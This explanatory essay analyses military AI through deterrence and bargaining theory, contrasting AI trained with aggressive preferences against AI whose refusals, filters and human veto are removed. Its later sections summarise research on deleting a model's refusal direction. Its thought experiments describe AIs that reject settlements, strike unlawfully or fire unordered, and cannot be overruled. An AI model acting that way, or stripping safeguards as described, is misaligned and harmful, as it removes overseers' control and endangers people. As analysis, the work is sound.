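# Aggressive Preferences and Removed Safeguards in Military AI

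## Why a state might want a military AI less restrained than itself

A military AI can be less restrained than the state that fields it in two ways. Its builders can give it aggressive preferences by training it to rank outcomes differently from the state, so that war counts as a smaller loss or victory as a larger gain. Or they can keep the state's ranking and remove safeguards, which are the refusals, rules and approvals that used to block certain actions. Public contracts and official orders document the removal of safeguards, but there is no public record of a state deploying an AI trained to be more warlike than its own government. The reasons a state might do so come from a theory of threats that is older than AI.

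The theory starts from the difficulty of deterring an adversary with a threat that would be irrational to carry out. Suppose a government threatens a war that would wreck both countries if an adversary seizes a border province. If the adversary seizes it anyway, fighting would lose the government far more than the province is worth, so a sensible government would let the province go. An adversary who foresees this has little reason to hold back, even if the government has the weapons to carry out its threat.

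One solution is to hand the decision to a delegate (a person or system that decides or acts for the state) that would carry out the threat. If the adversary knows that this delegate will fight, it stays out of the province, and the state avoids a war by employing an agent less restrained than itself.

### Deterrence, compellence and self-binding

Deterrence uses a threat to keep an adversary from doing something, such as crossing a border. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in *Arms and Influence* (1966), uses a threat to make an adversary do something, such as withdraw back across the border. Compellence is usually harder because the adversary has to give way in public, and the threatener has to set a deadline and act if the adversary misses it, whereas a deterrent threat can stand for decades. Both depend on credibility, which is how strongly the adversary believes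 the threatener would carry out the threat. Destructive power alone does not make a threat credible. A bigger arsenal makes the punishment worse, but it does not make a government more willing to start an exchange if the adversary can answer in kind.

Schelling's earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argues that the ability to bind oneself can be a strength in bargaining. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who sees the bridge burn knows that the army will fight if attacked. This works only if the adversary learns of the commitment and has not already made a conflicting one. Schelling extended the point to people who act on another's behalf. Extortionists hire thugs who like violence, and a government may openly give authority to a commander whose motives everyone knows, because such people will do things their employers might balk at.

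A machine can take the commander's place, and the nearest historical case is Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system that Horowitz (2026) describes from the surviving accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and check for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to strike the United States. Accounts differ on how it worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and it contained no AI in the modern sense. It was also meant for a slightly different problem from the one in the border province, since it made up for leaders who might be dead rather than, as a less restrained delegate does, for leaders who might be unwilling to act.

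Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also gives the main reason to doubt that states will want such delegates. Leaders generally try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, because they want to keep control of any nuclear use. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and Britain, France and China have also said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the less reason it will have to take dangerous risks with AI. If he is right, the state most likely to want an unrestrained machine is one that fears losing its leaders or its weapons in a first strike. He admits that the evidence is thin, since militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into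 nuclear systems. The national pledges he cites also cover only nuclear weapons.

### The bargaining model of war

How much a state could gain from a delegate depends on what the two sides would settle for without one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, set out the model that much later work uses. He asked why wars keep happening even though both sides lose by fighting. Because of those losses, some peaceful division should leave both better off.

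Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. On average, war is then worth p - c_A to A and 1 - p - c_B to B. Now let a settlement give A the share x and B the remainder. A prefers the settlement to war if x is greater than p - c_A. B prefers it if 1 - x is greater than 1 - p - c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer to settle whenever

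p - c_A < x < p + c_B

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists as long as war costs anything. (If a limit falls below 0 or above 1, the range stops there, since nobody can receive less than none of the prize or more than all of it.)

The range alone does not determine where in it the sides will settle. A common assumption is that they split evenly what they save by not fighting, c_A + c_B. A then receives its value for war plus half the saving:

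p - c_A + (c_A + c_B)/2 = p + (c_B - c_A)/2

So the side for which war is cheaper gets more than its odds of winning would suggest.

In a base case with even odds and equal costs (p = 0.5 and c_A = c_B = 0.2), war is worth 0.3 to each side. The bargaining range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and an even split gives each side 0.5, which is 0.2 more than fighting. The even split is a convention, and other bargaining procedures give different results. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can claim nearly 0.7, but if B makes the offer, A gets little more than 0.3.

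Fearon's result assumes only that there is some true probability that A would win, that the sides can divide the prize finely enough, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. If a side dislikes risk, the range of deals that both prefer to war widens, because that side values a gamble on war at less than its average outcome. Fearon found essentially two explanations that hold up for why rational states still go to war. One is that states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent both. The other is that in some situations a state cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that it will later have an incentive to break. The first explanation bears directly on threats, because any government would like its adversary to think that its c_A is low, which gives the adversary good reason to discount a mere announcement that it is.

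The model also covers the ruinous threat. The splitting formula assumes that a failure to agree means war. That is reasonable in the base case, because war is worth 0.3 to A and handing over everything would leave it with 0. But if A's cost of war rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, war is worth -0.1 to A. A would then rather give up the whole prize than fight, and B, knowing this, can take all of it.

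Suppose instead that A publicly and irrevocably hands the decision to a delegate that will fight unless A receives 0.6. B would keep 0.4 by conceding and can expect only 0.3 from fighting, so it concedes, and A gets 0.6 instead of nothing, without a war. But if B does not believe the delegate will fight, or has already bound itself to refuse, there is a war and A gets -0.1, which is worse than giving up the prize at the start.

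The basic model treats each side as a single actor with a single cost of war. When a state delegates the decision to fight, the cost that guides the decision may differ from the cost the country bears. Cheaper weapons instead lower the country's real cost. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that autonomous weapons let a military project power precisely and cheaply, which makes its threats more credible without a large mobilization. They add that these weapons also create new ways for a conflict to escalate unintentionally. A state with such weapons may bargain harder without any change in its preferences or safeguards.

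### What holds a military AI back

A human commander's restraint comes from a combination of temperament, training, orders and fear of a court-martial. An AI's sources of restraint are separate, and different organizations control them.

| Layer | How it restrains the system | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the system ranks outcomes | The developer, or a government that trains or retrains a model itself |
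| Refusals | The model declines requests that its training treats as harmful | The developer |
| Runtime filters | Separate software screens requests and outputs and blocks some of them | Whoever runs the system: the vendor or the military |
| Contract terms | Forbid the customer certain uses | Vendor and government together, until one of them forces a change |
| Rules of engagement | Orders on when, against whom and how force may be used | Political leaders and commanders |
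| Human approval | A person must agree before the system acts, or can stop it | The defense ministry by policy, the operator in the moment |

The top row concerns what the system aims at, and the other five limit what it may do. An AI with aggressive preferences differs in the top row, while one with removed safeguards lacks some of the limits in the others. The layers also fail in different ways. A refusal is part of the model, so every copy has it, and removing it usually takes further training or a deliberate trick. An operator can switch off a filter without changing the model. A contract term works only if the vendor can find out what the customer is doing. Rules of engagement are written for soldiers, so someone has to turn them into instructions that software can follow.

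The value of human approval is limited by the time and information the approver has. Horowitz warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much and stop looking for its errors. An officer who approves everything on the screen is not an effective safeguard. Systems also differ in how much approval they require. A human "in the loop" authorizes each engagement, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene.

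Some safeguards are automatic. Mishra and colleagues describe targeting systems that look for civilians and for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pause an engagement when they detect a risk. Other safeguards resemble ordinary office procedure. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8, 2026. Programmers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. The vendor must also guarantee by contract that it will not train public models on government data.

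In the United States, control over several of these layers moved from vendors to the government during 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), which led to an open dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. On June 5, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), it bars any company from disabling, degrading or modifying a fielded government AI system without federal approval. A vendor still builds the refusals into its model, but on this account it cannot add a new one without federal approval if it discovers dangerous behavior after delivery.

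### Present uses and US policy

Much of the military AI in the news is not a language model. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known program, began with image-recognition networks that picked out objects in surveillance data, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems process imagery and intercepted communications to propose targets. Language models do more of the supporting work. They write code and can draft scenarios for wargames. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human help. Modern Diplomacy reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos. None of these uses lets a language model decide to go to war. The practical concern for now is that a model that drafts the options or plays the adversary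 in a rehearsal can influence a decision that a human formally makes.

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that, as Liang notes, has never had a clear definition. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own.

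The directive does not ban such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version did not require a human in the loop. The 2023 revision kept that approach. The directive does require a senior review before development and another before fielding, but officials can waive these for urgent military need. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision made this process clearer without adding major new limits. Other governments use different wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states.

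The directive covers less than its reputation suggests. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover other agencies, such as the CIA. It also exempts cyber weapons. The directive governs weapon systems, so a language model that advises a president on whether to strike does not have to go through the reviews it requires, though bad advice at that level could do more harm than a faulty drone.

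Sources disagree on whether the human-judgment requirement survived 2026 intact. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently" removed it. Liang, writing in the summer, still treats it as established policy. That reading fits better with NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, an order that would have had little purpose if the January memo had already replaced the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that NSPM-11 also puts the directive on a yearly review for the first time. One stated aim of the update, quoted in a letter of protest from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The 90 days ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new text by December.

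In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would put the human-judgment requirement into law. According to Liang, the bill would require, among other things, that operators be able to intervene or shut an autonomous weapon down, that the weapon's target selection be recorded, and that it comply with the rules of engagement. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. The House passed a version on July 22 with less detail on autonomy and more deference to the Pentagon. By mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the full Senate had not taken up its bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise that would lapse if Congress did not enact it by January 3, 2027.

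Hegseth announced the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 without waiting for either text. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for its first operational capability is October 1, 2027.

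## How the two kinds differ

Aggressive preferences change how a decision-maker, whether a general or a machine, ranks outcomes, while removing safeguards widens the range of actions it may take.

Let u(x) measure how good outcome x is. Most military choices have uncertain outcomes, so u must reflect how much better one outcome is than another as well as their order. An AI that agrees with its government that peace is better than war, but thinks the difference is small, will take risks that the government would not. Let P be the set of permitted actions, which is usually smaller than the set of actions the AI could physically take. For each action in P, the decision-maker averages u over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average.

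Write u_S for the state's own ranking, and start with a delegate that shares this ranking and keeps to the permitted actions: (u_S, P). The two changes are then:

- **Aggressive preferences:** (u_S, P) becomes (u_D, P), where u_D puts less weight than u_S on the losses of war, or more on punishment or victory.
- **Removed safeguards:** (u_S, P) becomes (u_S, P+), where P+ contains all of P and at least one further action.

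An AI with removed safeguards can still do everything it could do before, so it changes its choice only if a new action looks better by the state's ranking. If its forecasts are right and the adversary behaves as before, removing the safeguards cannot leave the state worse off. Neither condition is safe to assume, since the AI may misjudge an action it has never taken, and an adversary who learns about the new options may react to them. But an AI with aggressive preferences can leave the state worse off even if its forecasts are perfect and the adversary does not react, because its preferences differ from the state's.

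Removing the human veto is a different change from both. A veto here means the power to cancel a decision that the system has already made. A requirement to get approval before acting is a safeguard, because it limits what the system may do alone. Without the veto, the AI has the same ranking and the same permitted actions, but its decisions are hard to reverse. A cautious AI that nobody can overrule will still accept any settlement that its government would have accepted. The delegate in the earlier example, which would fight unless its state received 0.6 of the prize, needed both aggressive preferences and freedom from a veto. If the state's leaders could have overruled it, the adversary could have waited for them to do so.

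### A settlement, an unlawful strike and an unordered escalation

Three thought experiments illustrate the definitions. The first uses the base case of the bargaining model, in which war is worth 0.3 to the state, and the adversary offers a settlement of 0.4. The state would accept, and so would an AI that shares its ranking, with or without safeguards. But an AI that counts the cost of war as only 0.05 instead of 0.2 values war at 0.45, so it rejects the offer and leaves the state 0.1 worse off on average. It would have accepted 0.5, so aggressive preferences do not lead to war in every negotiation. An AI that shares the state's ranking would also reject the offer if removing its safeguards allowed a surprise attack that raised the value of war above 0.4, but the settlement would then no longer be better for the state than war.

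Next, suppose that the two sides are at war, and that destroying a city's water plant would break the law of war but force an early surrender. The attacking state would prefer this outcome even after reprisals and the loss of some allies. An AI without safeguards would carry out the strike, but an aggressive AI whose rules of engagement still forbid it would not, however highly it values victory. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* calls an act "better-but-wrong" if morality forbids it even though its outcome is better than those of permissible alternatives, as when a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. The strike has the same structure, except that its outcome is better for the state's interests rather than morally better.

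In the last case, a foreign patrol aircraft strays across the border. The rules let the AI either warn it off or shoot it down, and nobody has given an order. Shooting it down would start a round of retaliation that would harm the state far more than the intrusion did. An AI that values punishment for its own sake may fire anyway, while one that ranks the outcomes as the state does warns the aircraft off, even if its builders have removed all its safeguards.

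This last result assumes that both AIs correctly predict the consequences. An AI with the state's ranking might also fire if it wrongly predicted that the adversary would back down. A single incident therefore rarely shows which kind of AI caused it. An investigator would need to know what the system predicted and what its rules allowed before attributing the incident to its preferences.

### The objection that a prohibition is a large penalty

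The definitions treat a prohibition as something separate from a preference. A critic can argue that this is only a difference in bookkeeping:

1. For any AI that obeys a prohibition, one can describe another AI that has no prohibition but makes the same choices, because it attaches a large enough penalty to the forbidden act.
2. If two AIs would make the same choices in every situation, they have the same preferences.
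3. So an AI that obeys a prohibition already has a preference against the forbidden act.
4. Removing the prohibition removes that preference.

It would follow that removing safeguards is just one way of making an AI's preferences more aggressive.

The construction behind the first premise keeps u for every action in P and subtracts a penalty K from the value of every action outside P. If K is larger than anything a forbidden act could gain, the AI chooses exactly as it would under the prohibition. Philosophers call this "consequentializing", because it turns a theory with rules into one that only evaluates consequences. As Schroeder puts it, an absolute ban on lying becomes an infinite disvalue that each person assigns to her own lies.

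The penalty must apply only to the AI's own actions, not to every instance of the harm. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than a goal to maximize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a case in which A can stop W from killing three people only by killing B. On Nozick's view, A may not kill B, even though fewer people would die. A penalty on all killings would favor killing B, since three killings would incur a larger penalty than one. Similarly, an AI whose rules forbid hitting ambulances will not hit one to stop the adversary from hitting three, whereas an AI that minds every wrecked ambulance equally will.

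Some constraints also forbid a violation now even if it would prevent several later ones by the same person, so a violation today must carry a much larger penalty than one next week. Schroeder notes that a moral philosopher may reasonably find such values hard to believe. An engineer has less reason to worry, because the penalty only needs to produce the right behavior.

Uncertainty is a harder problem for the engineer, because nearly every shot carries some chance of hitting a protected site. If the penalty for hitting one is infinite, even a one-in-a-million chance outweighs any gain and the AI never fires. A finite penalty lets a large enough gain override the rule. Rules of engagement usually avoid both results by forbidding fire unless a condition holds, such as positive identification of the target. The engineer can do the same by penalizing firing without identification instead of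 the harm that follows. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom Schroeder cites, treats emergencies similarly. She reads a rule that permits killing only when it saves at least 50 lives as an absolute constraint against killing to save fewer than 50.

Some rules may be broken by anyone who pays compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick wavers on whether moral boundaries work this way. In one chapter he lets people cross another person's boundaries without consent as long as they compensate that person fully, while elsewhere he insists on consent. If a military may break a rule whenever it is willing to pay compensation, the rule is a finite penalty, and the critic is right about it.

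Philosophers still disagree about how well constraints fit into a theory of value. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that they fit best in a consequentialist theory in which an outcome's value can differ between agents. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) defends constraints even within a theory whose values are the same for everyone, as long as agents assess outcomes in the first person. By contrast, *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* argues that such constraints do not fit a theory that grounds all reasons for action in value. For a machine, it seems best to grant the first premise, because although what grounds a constraint matters to moral theory, the critic only needs a penalty that produces the same choices.

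The second premise is much weaker. Schroeder finds its best defense in James Dreier, who suspects that calling an outcome good just means calling it worthy of choice. If that is right, a theory with constraints and its penalty version are the same theory in different notation. Schroeder replies with a view sketched by Nozick, on which people should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human for others. Happiness comes in degrees and allows trade-offs, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. It is reasonable to treat two considerations that work so differently as separate, even if a single formula can reproduce the choices they lead to.

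There is also a practical reason to keep them separate. Schroeder describes a system of logic that ranks every permitted act above every forbidden one, then sorts each group by the happiness it produces. A forbidden act that would produce more happiness than the permitted ones can therefore rank no higher than just below the worst of them, where it looks like an act that narrowly fails the standard. If a military AI reported only this kind of ranking, a forbidden strike that would win the war would appear below the least useful permitted option. Its commanders could not see from the ranking that the strike would achieve more than any permitted option, and that the AI would start choosing it if someone removed the prohibition.

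### Limits the state values and limits from outside

Even if a prohibition is a penalty, its source matters. Suppose a vendor trains its model to refuse to plan air strikes, but the government buying the model never shared the vendor's objection. In the critic's terms, the model's ranking is the government's ranking minus a penalty the vendor added. Removing the penalty leaves the government's own ranking. Even if the critic calls this a change of preference, it brings the AI's preferences closer to its state's, whereas aggressive preferences move them further away. The Pentagon's January 2026 demand that vendors accept "any lawful use" was aimed, at least on paper, at limits added by vendors, since it left legal limits in place.

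Orders work slightly differently. Suppose an AI attaches a large penalty to disobeying its rules of engagement, and a commander withdraws the rule against striking bridges. The penalty for disobedience stays the same, but striking a bridge no longer counts as disobedience. The AI's choice changes because the facts have changed, so the critic's fourth premise fails even when obedience is described in terms of penalties.

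The critic is right about one important kind of case. A government may care about hospitals for their own sake, while its engineers build an AI that ranks outcomes only by territory and the government's own casualties, and rely on a prohibition to protect hospitals. If the government later removes the prohibition to speed up targeting, the AI will bomb a hospital for a gain that the government itself would consider too small. The prohibition was the only part of the system that reflected the government's concern for hospitals. Without it, the AI's ranking of outcomes is harsher than its state's, so the AI has aggressive preferences, even if officials record only the removal of a safeguard.

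To tell these cases apart, one can ask whether the government would keep the limit if nobody could enforce it. A state that obeys the laws of war only because it fears reprisals has already counted those reprisals among the consequences of a strike, so the law is an outside limit for that state. A state that would obey anyway values the limit itself. The answer may be unclear in practice because different parts of a government can want different things. In 2026, a Senate committee voted to write the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons into law while the Pentagon was revising the directive that contains it. Whether an AI departs from its state's values may then depend on whose values within the state are used as the standard.

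### A rule that exists to prevent escalation

A rule of engagement that a state adopts because it fears war is harder to classify. Suppose an air-defense AI may not fire at aircraft within 20 kilometers of the border. The rule expresses something the state values, but removing it may not make the AI's preferences more aggressive, because the AI's ranking may already reflect the state's fear of war. If it does, and the AI understands how the neighbor would respond, it will hold fire without the rule, just as it warned off the stray aircraft.

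The rule is useful when the AI does not understand the situation. Headquarters may know that the two governments are negotiating in secret and that a shot near the border would end the talks. An AI that follows the rule will hold fire even though it does not know about the talks. If the state removes the rule, the AI may shoot down an aircraft that its state would have wanted left alone. The result looks exactly like aggression, but the AI still ranks outcomes as it did before and has only lost a safeguard that made up for missing information.

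Supplying the missing information distinguishes the two kinds. An AI that shares the state's ranking will hold fire once it learns about the talks. An aggressive AI may understand that the shot would end them and still fire. Better intelligence would therefore help in the first case, but only a change to the AI's goals would help in the second.

### Refusals and values in trained models

So far the ranking and the limits have been separate parts that a builder could alter one at a time, but a language model has no such parts. Training produces both its refusals and whatever values it has by adjusting the same large set of numbers, the model's weights. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether someone can remove the refusals without changing the values.

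An early result suggested that removing safeguards was easy. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity, and that deleting it stops the model from refusing harmful requests (recounted in Reblitz-Richardson, 2026, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*).

Later that year, in *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three small models before chat training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions, and both groups refused only 3% of harmless ones. In two of the three models, chat training seemed to strengthen an existing mechanism. If a model learns to refuse from the same text that teaches it everything else, refusal seems less like a separate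 part that can be removed.

The training text for the first two models may have included answers from earlier chatbots, or developers may have filtered it for safety, so the base models' refusals may not come from ordinary human writing. The third model, LLaMA 1, was trained on data almost entirely from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and they seemed to rely on a different mechanism from those of its chat version.

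Reblitz-Richardson's newer work points more toward separate origins. It follows OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes copies saved at different stages of training. The model's internal representation of moral content formed before chat training and was almost fixed by the time chat training began. Later training rotated it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its similarity to the nearest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score close to 0. This is compatible with the finding that base models refuse, because a base model can refuse by one mechanism and chat training can then build another. Kissane and colleagues suspected that roughly this had happened with LLaMA 1.

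Removing a model's refusals can impair its moral judgment even if the two have separate origins, but this happened in only one of the two models. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction from OLMo-3, its refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its scores on a test of moral judgment barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama-3.1, the same kind of deletion cut accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to about 0.60. Deleting random directions left accuracy at about 0.75, so the loss was not just the result of damaging the model. His explanation is that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content, whereas OLMo's depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm. On this evidence, a military that removes a model's refusals may change only what the model will do, or may also impair its moral judgment, depending on the model. The study has a single author, used small open models, and ran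 its most detailed causal tests on OLMo-3, which refuses fairly little to begin with.

Other studies support the narrower claim that recognizing harm and refusing are distinct. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found signs of each at different points in the text a model processes. In a test designed to distinguish them, pushing the model along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect on its answers from pushing it along the refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split in a multilingual model, which detected harm in its middle layers but produced the refusal in later ones.

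The split also shows in what models write. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations from seven families to help users get around rules, including rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In 57.5% of cases the models engaged with the reasons against following the rule, but they declined to help regardless. This suggests that a refusal is often a poor guide to what a model judges to be right. A vendor's model could therefore refuse a lawful and defensible military request, and removing its refusals would not necessarily override its moral judgment.

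None of this quite measures how a model ranks outcomes. A model can judge correctly that a strike is wrong and still choose it, so a stable score on moral questions does not show that its attitude to war is unchanged. The way a builder removes refusals may also matter, because further training on a narrow set of harmful examples can change how a model behaves elsewhere. A more direct check would give the model the cases of the 0.4 offer and the stray aircraft before and after the change, with the same information and permitted actions. If the model accepted the offer and warned off the aircraft before the change, but rejects the offer and fires afterward, the procedure has changed its preferences as well as its limits.

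## What aggressive preferences buy in bargaining

An AI that minds war less than its state does will sometimes make choices that the state regrets, such as turning down the offer of 0.4. The state may still come out ahead, because the adversary adjusts its behavior to its opponent. Economists call the deliberate use of this effect strategic delegation, in which an owner appoints an agent with different aims in order to change what rivals do. They worked out much of the mathematics for companies, where the payoffs are easier to write down than in war.

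### Managers who do not maximize profit

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, begins with Schelling's remark about commanders whose motives everyone knows and applies it to a monopoly. Firm B is the only seller in a market that firm A is considering entering. Entry is profitable for A only if B does not fight back, for instance with a price war. Once A has entered, B earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so a manager who cares only about profit will share it. A foresees this and enters. But if B's owners appoint a manager who cares more about dominating the market than about profit, and A knows it, A stays out. B then keeps its monopoly without a price war, and its owners earn more than they would have with a manager who cared only about profit.

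How far would owners take this if their rivals could do the same? Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, model two firms in two stages. Each owner first decides how to reward its manager. The managers then learn each other's contracts and choose how much to produce. The reward depends on a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

α × profit + (1 - α) × sales revenue

If α is 1, the manager pursues profit alone. If α is below 1, the manager counts only part of the firm's costs, treating a unit that costs c to make as if it cost αc. This manager produces more, and the rival manager, who expects the extra output to push the price down, produces less. An AI with aggressive preferences likewise counts only part of the cost of war.

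In an example where both firms have the same costs, each earns 100 with profit-minded managers. By Fershtman and Judd's formulas, if only one owner chooses the best mixture, that owner earns 112.5 and the rival's profit falls to 56.25. If both owners choose their best mixtures, each earns 72. So even when the strategy succeeds, the rival loses much more than the owner gains, and the rival has a strong reason to copy it.

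This works only if the rival knows about the contract, since a manager cannot react to secret incentives. Fershtman and Judd note that each owner would want its manager's incentives to be common knowledge. A state with an aggressive AI would likewise want its rivals to know the AI's preferences, though proving what an AI values is harder than showing someone a contract.

An owner could also get the rival to back off by ordering its manager to produce a large fixed quantity. But Fershtman and Judd assume that owners write contracts before they know demand or costs, so a fixed order would often turn out badly, whereas a manager with altered aims can adapt to conditions. Similarly, a state might prefer an aggressive AI to a delegate that fights unless it receives exactly 0.6, partly because the state does not know which crisis it will face and a fixed demand is right for only one.

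### Leaders who gain more from war than their countries

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) applies the same idea to governments. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country does. A dictator who keeps much of the plunder or a general who gains power from fighting has a bias above 1. A politician who expects to lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1. Only the ratio matters, so a larger share of the gains has the same effect as a smaller share of the risk. Jackson and Morelli intend the term to cover anything that makes a decision-maker's incentives differ from the country's, which would include a preference for victory that an AI acquired in training, even though the AI collects no plunder.

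Their central result, "unbiased peace", is that two countries whose leaders both have a bias of 1 never fight, provided that one can compensate the other (with money, territory or some other concession) and the recipient can bind itself to keep the peace afterward. The reasoning is the same as for Fearon's bargaining range. If a leader is strongly biased, there may be no payment that both sides prefer to war, even if both know the exact odds of winning.

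In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A country that fights can expect a gain of 20 (half of 40) and a loss of 30 (the cost of 10 plus half of 40), so an unbiased leader keeps the peace. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain as 60 and wants to fight. An unbiased opponent would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, and the biased leader counts that payment as 30, just enough to keep the peace. The country with the biased leader ends up with 110 and the other with 90. But if both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war, which leaves each country with 90 on average.

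The biased leader helps only because the opponent can make transfers. Without them, the only decision left is whether to fight, and a leader who weighs war as the country does will make that decision best. Jackson and Morelli's model leaves out the kind of deterrence in Vickers's example, because a country that is attacked always fights, so its willingness to resist is never in doubt. Together, the two models suggest that aggressive preferences are useful when the adversary has something to concede, or when it might otherwise seize something that the state would not fight to keep.

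The biased side must also be able to promise credibly that it won't attack after it is paid. Jackson and Morelli give a case in which a leader with a bias of 4 faces an equally wealthy country that would pay up to 10 for peace. A payment of 10 would raise the aggressor's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, so the aggressor would take the money and attack anyway. A payment of 8 would hardly change the odds and would keep the peace. An adversary facing an aggressive AI has the same worry, because a concession large enough to satisfy the AI today may make its next attack more likely to succeed. By contrast, if each side's odds are proportional to its wealth, an unbiased leader never wants to attack, so it doesn't need to make such a promise.

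It is still unclear whether hawkish leaders have won their countries better terms in practice. This is partly because, as Jackson and Morelli point out, researchers have mostly studied wars that happened rather than concessions that prevented war.

### The base case with an aggressive delegate

Fearon's model gives a simpler way to measure the gain. This illustration builds on the base case, and its numbers do not come from any published study or real dispute. A hands the negotiation to the AI that turned down the offer of 0.4. That AI counts A's cost of war as 0.05 instead of 0.2. B knows this, and A's leaders cannot overrule the AI.

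The AI accepts nothing below 0.45, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.3-0.7 to 0.45-0.7. An even split then puts the settlement at 0.575 instead of 0.5, and A's state gains 0.075 without a war. B receives 0.425, which is less than before but more than the 0.3 it could expect from fighting.

If war broke out, A's state would still get only 0.3. Cheaper weapons that lowered its real cost of war to 0.05 would lead to the same settlement, but the state would get 0.45 if it had to fight.

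More generally, if the delegate counts the cost of war as d, the settlement gives A

p + (c_B - d)/2

so each reduction of 0.1 in d brings A another 0.05. A negative d means that the delegate values war for itself, and would fight even for a prize it expected only to break even on. The formula holds until d falls below -0.2, where the least the AI would accept exceeds the most that B would give.

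| Cost of war as the delegate counts it | Least the delegate accepts | What A's state gets | What B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the state's own view) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| -0.1 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| -0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| -0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 (war) | 0.3 (war) |

In the last row, the AI accepts nothing below 0.75, while B offers at most 0.7. War follows, and A's state gets 0.3, which is 0.2 less than it would have obtained with an AI that shared its view.

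The size of the gain also depends on who makes the offers. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, an AI that counts the cost as 0.05 adds nothing, because A already gets nearly 0.7. If B makes the offer, the same AI raises A's share from about 0.3 to about 0.45. Jackson and Morelli's example is closer to the second case, since they assume the threatened country pays the smallest amount that prevents a war. Aggressive preferences therefore help a state most when it would otherwise bargain from a weak position.

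### Choosing the right degree of aggression

The table suggests that aggressive delegates need not lead to war. A's state can choose the AI in the second-to-last row instead of the one in the last row, and so obtain nearly everything B is willing to give without ever having to fight.

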